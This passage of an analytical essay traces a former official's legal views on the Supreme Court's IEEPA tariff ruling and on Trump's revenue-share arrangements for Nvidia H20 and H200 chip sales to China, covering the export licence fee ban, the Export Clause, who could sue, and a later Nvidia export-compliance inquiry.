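The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, called the decision "a sharp rebuke" to the administration. Harrell told Schneider that it was in some ways narrow, since Trump could still embargo a country such as Iran and use other tariff laws. The Court also chose the ground Harrell considered safest for sanctions. Some risk remains for unusual uses of IEEPA, such as the rules on Chinese cars. Three justices declined to exempt emergency laws from the major questions doctrine, though they limited their reasoning on foreign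 affairs to tariffs.

The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling* reported that Kavanaugh made the same point about other laws in his dissent. On the day of the ruling, Trump announced a 10% tariff under section 122. Harrell had estimated in November that Trump could rebuild more than half of his IEEPA tariffs, which made up about 70% of the tariffs he had imposed in his second term. Harrell expected new lawsuits to go country by country, because flaws in an investigation of France would not show that an investigation of Vietnam was flawed. Anderson, Claussen and colleagues (2026) discussed the ruling on 4 March in *The Tariffs Decision and What Comes Next*, with the coming fights over the replacement tariffs also on the agenda.

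The Court gave no guidance on refunds. Harrell said the government had collected about $140 billion from some 300,000 companies by December, while Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup* gives a total of over $200 billion. Harrell called the tariffs illegal taxes and thought companies could sue to recover them. Kavanaugh objected that some importers had already passed the cost on to customers, according to MPR News' *Supreme Court strikes down Trump's tariffs* (2026). On Carnegie's podcast, Harrell cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that consumers bore about 55% of the cost, which makes this a serious objection. Full refunds would reimburse some importers for costs their customers paid.

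Harrell expected little effect on talks with China, where Trump already had section 301 tariffs from his first term, which Harrell told ChinaTalk he had strongly supported. He also favoured "a fairly broad decoupling" from China, excluding things like furniture and shoes, and said this went further than most of the Biden administration had wanted. He criticised that administration for never deciding what it wanted economically from trade, and thought it should have been readier to threaten allies who would not cooperate on China. He therefore objected to the IEEPA tariffs without opposing tariffs in general, though he had opposed a 10% global tariff on policy grounds in 2024.

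### Emergency powers and "creative lawyering"

In 2024 Harrell had asked for "creative lawyering" with existing statutes, including IEEPA, without saying how to tell when a creative reading becomes unlawful. His case against the tariffs suggests that a president may put the powers listed in a statute to new uses but may not add to them. The restrictions on Chinese cars pass this test because IEEPA expressly lets a president prohibit imports, but tariffs fail it because IEEPA does not list them.

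His argument from history is harder to reconcile with his other views. He told Lawfare that Congress meant IEEPA for sudden and probably temporary emergencies, like the Arab oil embargo of the 1970s. By that standard, 20 years of export controls and lasting limits on Chinese cars are also doubtful. Harrell admitted that the law had "evolved away from an emergency use" long before Trump's tariffs, and his "creative drafting" would help sanctions continue to use it outside emergencies. His position is consistent only if the statute's wording determines what the law allows, regardless of what Congress expected in 1977.

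He did not think lawyers could solve the larger problem. On Carnegie's podcast he said that Congress had been "complicit" in the growth of presidential power, because it had complained about Trump's tariffs without passing a law to stop them. He told Cass that a change in trade policy as large as Trump's should go through Congress, though he knew from experience how hard it is to get Congress to act.

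## Selling AI chips to China for a share of the revenue, from August 2025

In August 2025, while the tariff cases were on their way to the Supreme Court, Trump began asking for money on exports too. His administration had effectively banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, as Beijing retaliated against his tariffs, but relented in July. On 11 August Trump told reporters that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Trump had asked for 20%. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, he recalled telling Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something". AMD, Nvidia's American rival, would pay the same share on its MI308 chip.

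Harrell argued in 2024 that officials need to believe in a policy to carry it out well. But the August 2025 announcement surprised BIS, and some of its lawyers learned of the deal from the news.

Harrell explained the deal on TBPN, a daily technology show, on 11 August and on NPR the next morning. The longest discussion was on the *Scaling Laws* episode of 19 August.

### What the 15% does

Harrell began that episode by cautioning that nobody outside the deal knew its terms. The payment might be a condition of the licences or a separate promise, perhaps to build factories in the United States. No one had said whether the 15% applied to gross or net revenue. He had seen Washington announce trade deals with the European Union and Japan that summer, after which the two sides of each deal described it quite differently. His caution was sensible, because a BIS official told Export Compliance Daily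 that the licences did not list the payment as a condition.

Harrell told Rozenshtein and colleagues that, if the press reports were right, it was "basically impossible" to see a national security purpose in the payment. If the H20 is dangerous in Chinese hands, it is just as dangerous after Nvidia has paid. A government worried about the chip could require a weaker version or restrict who may buy it, though he admitted on TBPN that restricting the buyers is very hard. He also looked for a precedent and found only small administrative charges, such as the roughly $4,000 a year that arms exporters pay to register with the State Department.

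On TBPN he applied the same reasoning to the main argument for selling the chips. If the aim is to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, Washington should want the chips to be cheap, and a 15% charge makes them more expensive relative to Huawei's. One of the hosts joked that America should subsidise the exports instead. This reasoning assumes that Chinese buyers end up paying the charge, but Harrell said on *Scaling Laws* that the H20 was an old design and cheap to make, so Nvidia could absorb the 15% and still earn a very high margin. If Nvidia does absorb it, the charge does little to weaken China's dependence and nothing to increase it.

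He also worried that the deal created "perverse budgetary incentives" for future licensing decisions. Officials used to ask whether a sale would harm national security, and now they would have a reason to approve a harmful one "because they want the cash". This argument is more convincing about presidents than about agencies. As Rozenshtein pointed out, the money was going to the Treasury, so BIS would not get to spend it. A president has more use for new revenue, and the president made this deal.

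Sam Winter-Levy said on the episode that the April licence requirement had cost Nvidia about $15 billion or $16 billion in revenue and that 15% of this was something like $600 million. But 15% of $15 billion is $2.25 billion, which is close to the Wall Street estimate of about $2 billion that the Tax Policy Center cites. Either amount is tiny beside the federal budget, so Winter-Levy's conclusion that the money could not justify the sales still holds. Harrell agreed that the money was almost immaterial, but this weakens his own argument about incentives, because money that matters so little is less likely to tempt anyone into approving a dangerous licence.

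Harrell said the deal came about because Huang persuaded Trump that the H20 was too old to be a threat, and Trump, who made his living in New York real estate, then wanted a commission. He declined Rozenshtein's invitation to psychoanalyse the president, but said that Trump prefers taxing trade to taxing incomes and wrongly thinks of the proceeds as free money.

### Whether the H20 was too good to sell

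Harrell's legal argument does not depend on how powerful the H20 is, and he told Rozenshtein that he deferred to Winter-Levy and Janet Egan "on all things AI". On TBPN he said he favoured controlling the H20 but saw arguments on both sides. He was firmer the next day in the NPR interview, Connecticut Public's *A look at the deal to allow Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). He said that selling the chips posed a national security risk because, although two or three years out of date, they were better than anything China could make itself.

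He also told TBPN why the Biden administration had been so strict. Many of its officials believed that within a few years, perhaps by 2027 or 2030, AI would begin improving itself and reach artificial general intelligence, roughly matching people at most kinds of thinking. If so, even a 12-month lead would be very valuable. They chose to restrict chips because China already had good engineers and software is very hard to contain, whereas Chinese chips were three to five years behind. Harrell attributed this view to his former colleagues and did not say whether he shared it. When a host suggested that Trump's officials must expect slower progress, Harrell doubted it. He thought they disagreed among themselves, and that the winning argument was simply that the H20 was no longer state of the art.

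Egan and Winter-Levy made the strategic case against the sales. They argued that millions of H20s would relieve China's shortage of computing power, and that Washington, after asking its allies to make sacrifices, was now taking a share of the revenue. Egan would rather have Chinese companies rent chips than buy them. American cloud companies would own the chips and Chinese customers would use them remotely, so Washington could cut off access if relations got worse. Winter-Levy thought the dispute depended partly on how important AI becomes. The deal would make much more sense if AI proves to be a fairly ordinary technology than if it decides the balance of power within three to five years.

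Trump defended the sales by calling the H20 "obsolete" and saying that China already had the same thing under a different name. Egan said that China could not make its equal, and the memory figures for Huawei's best chip support her. Nvidia had a better argument. Its spokesperson told Export Compliance Daily that America had lost its lead in mobile technology and "cannot repeat 5G", and that American AI technology could become the world's standard. Harrell thought Huang made this kind of argument in good faith as well as for commercial reasons. The commercial reasons were less obvious than they seem, because Nvidia already had more orders than it could fill. Winter-Levy's explanation was that demand elsewhere might ease, and Nvidia did not want to be shut out of China if it did.

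### The fee ban and the Export Clause

Harrell's simplest legal point concerns ECRA, the 2018 law behind the chip controls, which says that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an export licence application (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c)). He found it very hard to reconcile that with a payment Nvidia had to make to get a licence. The government could answer that the payment is a separate agreement, but Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing under Biden, told Export Compliance Daily that the legal authority would be "murky" even then. The words "in connection with" are broad, but no court seems to have interpreted them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

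The constitutional argument rests on the Export Clause: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Harrell traced the clause to colonial anger at British taxes on American exports. Rozenshtein, who teaches constitutional law and once worked on export controls at the Justice Department, said he had not known the clause existed.

The Supreme Court has read the Constitution's ban on export taxes strictly. It has struck down taxes on the shipping documents for exported goods and on the insurance of exported cargo, and Future Perfect cites a 1996 case involving IBM in which the Court enforced the ban. The Court does allow general taxes that happen to fall on exporters, such as a tax on a company's whole net income, and fees that match the cost of a government service, but a flat percentage of sales to China is neither.

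Harrell expected the government to make two replies. The first is that the H20 is made in Taiwan, so it may not count as exported from any American state. The second is that Nvidia's design, the only thing that does leave California, is intellectual property and arguably not an "article".

He said he would "enjoy litigating this" and thought that a challenger should win. That seems optimistic for the H20. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the payments are illegal, but accepts that some cases limit the clause to goods shipped from American soil and that the Supreme Court has not settled the point. The government can consistently say that a Taiwanese-made chip needs a licence but lacks the clause's protection, because ECRA covers foreign-made goods with enough American content, while the clause refers to exports "from any State".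 Harrell had insisted on the exact words of the law in the tariff case, but here they help the government. His better argument is the ban on licence fees.

### Who would sue

A US court can consider these arguments only if someone with standing sues, meaning someone harmed by what they are challenging. Nvidia had agreed to the deal, and Harrell understood why, since the company could either keep 85% of the Chinese revenue or get none of it.

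Harrell thought almost nobody else would qualify, because a company would probably have to apply for a licence to sell a similar chip and be told to pay. When Egan asked whether Nvidia might sue years later to get its money back, Harrell said he had not thought that through. He thought there might be no lawsuit if the payments were limited to Nvidia and AMD. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just suggested extending the idea to other exports, and if that happened, Harrell expected some exporter to sue rather than pay.

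### From the Xi meeting to the H200

By November the question was whether Trump would let China buy better chips. He had just met Xi Jinping, apparently without offering him Nvidia's high-end chips. On the ChinaTalk episode with Oren Cass, Harrell credited Trump and his advisers for this and called it very important for national security. He also wondered whether Huang would be back in the Oval Office "in another three weeks" to reopen the matter. Cass agreed that one such meeting could change the policy at any time.

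Harrell and Cass both wanted Congress to legislate on the sales. Harrell said that the United States should not offer China its most advanced chips or bargain over them in trade talks. A law against the sales would stop a president from trading the chips away, and would also let him tell Beijing that he had no power to discuss them. Cass supported the GAIN AI Act, a narrower bill that would block a sale to China when an American company wanted to buy the same chips. He compared the hope of making China dependent on American chips to what people said in 1999 about moving factories there.

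Harrell's worry was well founded. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue. A speaker at a CFR media briefing described the H200 as Nvidia's second-best chip and six times better than the best one then available to China. Harrell's rule against selling the "most advanced" chips does not quite cover the H200, because Trump held back the newer Blackwell, but his objection on NPR to selling chips better than China could make does. He does not seem to have commented publicly on the H200 decision or the 25% share.

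This time the administration gave the payment a legal form. On 14 January 2026 Trump used section 232, the national security tariff law, to impose a 25% import tariff on chips such as the H200. The next day BIS replaced its presumption against licences for these chips with case-by-case review. It also required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they went to China, so an H200 shipped from Taiwan enters the United States and incurs the tariff on its way there. Trump's proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and almost every other domestic use. Heise's *AI Chips for China*, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the detour to the constitutional ban on export taxes.

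Bringing the chips through the United States lets the government use Section 232, which, unlike IEEPA, clearly allows tariffs. But the chips now leave from an American state, so the government can no longer use either of the replies Harrell had foreseen to his Export Clause argument. That argument is therefore considerably stronger against the H200 charge than it was against the H20 deal. Section 232 allows the president to "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, and the Congressional Research Service observes that the government may have done the reverse and adjusted imports in order to impose a tariff. Because the government's own testing rule brings the chips into the country, it is a weak defence to say that Nvidia could avoid the charge by making them in the United States, or that the tariff might still catch a few imports for domestic use.

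### Why the exporters stayed out of court

Harrell was right that Nvidia and AMD would not sue over the original deal. His forecast about other exporters is harder to judge. The payments spread to a better chip and became official policy, but they still covered only a few AI chips. The only lawsuit the Congressional Research Service mentioned in March 2026 came from two Nvidia shareholders, who had asked a Delaware court in January for access to company records but did not ask it to cancel the arrangement. An exporter that got the payments struck down in court might then lose its licence. Harrell had seen this problem for Nvidia, but it would also discourage other exporters from suing.

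Dong, who works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, takes a much wider view of standing. She argues that Trump granted the licences because of the payments, so anyone harmed by the licences can challenge the payments. That could include American cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, AI developers whose Chinese rivals get better chips, and buyers who wait longer for their orders. States such as California might sue because the payments reduce the company profits they tax.

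Harrell's account of events weakens her argument about the H20. The administration had said in July that it would grant the licences, and the 15% charge came in August, so the sales might have gone ahead without it. Her argument is stronger for the H200, because Trump announced those sales and the 25% charge together. Many of her plaintiffs would still be reluctant to sue, because cloud companies and AI developers depend on Nvidia for chips. Cass had told ChinaTalk that everybody was scared of the company for that reason. The states do not have that problem, but they can claim lost tax only if Nvidia sells chips and bears the charge.

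For months, there were no H200 sales to China from which the government could take a share. A Commerce Department official told Congress in late February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported. Nvidia said in November that it had made only "limited shipments" and had stopped.

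These figures offer a rough test of Harrell's warning about incentives. Officials who mainly wanted the money would probably have approved more than a quarter of the chips. But they did approve 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. The figures don't show what BIS would have done without the 25% share of revenue.

### The inquiry into Nvidia's export compliance

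In November 2026 attention shifted from the chips Nvidia had permission to sell to those it may have failed to keep out of China. Huang stepped down amid allegations of an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. The American government was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's board took direct charge of export compliance, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 22 November Bessent said he wanted to know who at the company had been aware of possible failures. Two days later, Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List on the same day that Nvidia reinstated Huang.

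Bessent criticised the Commerce Department for taking so long to restrict exports to Megaspeed. The department's investigators had begun looking at the company in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. Most of the account of what followed comes from unnamed officials, who told The New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, the month of the 15% deal, and that the case later moved to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", and no charges were public by 1 December.

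Harrell had feared that revenue would make the government lenient, but the reporting points more to Nvidia's access to officials. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) cites sources who said the same general counsel spoke to officials several times a day. Megaspeed also shows the risk of Chinese customers renting chips from a company other than the trusted American ones Egan had in mind.

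Bessent said on 20 November that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits because the administration had just restricted China's remote access to the newest ones. But Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said in EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026) that the scrutiny had made tighter controls more likely. Harrell does not seem to have commented publicly on the inquiry, though neither of his November appearances has a published transcript.
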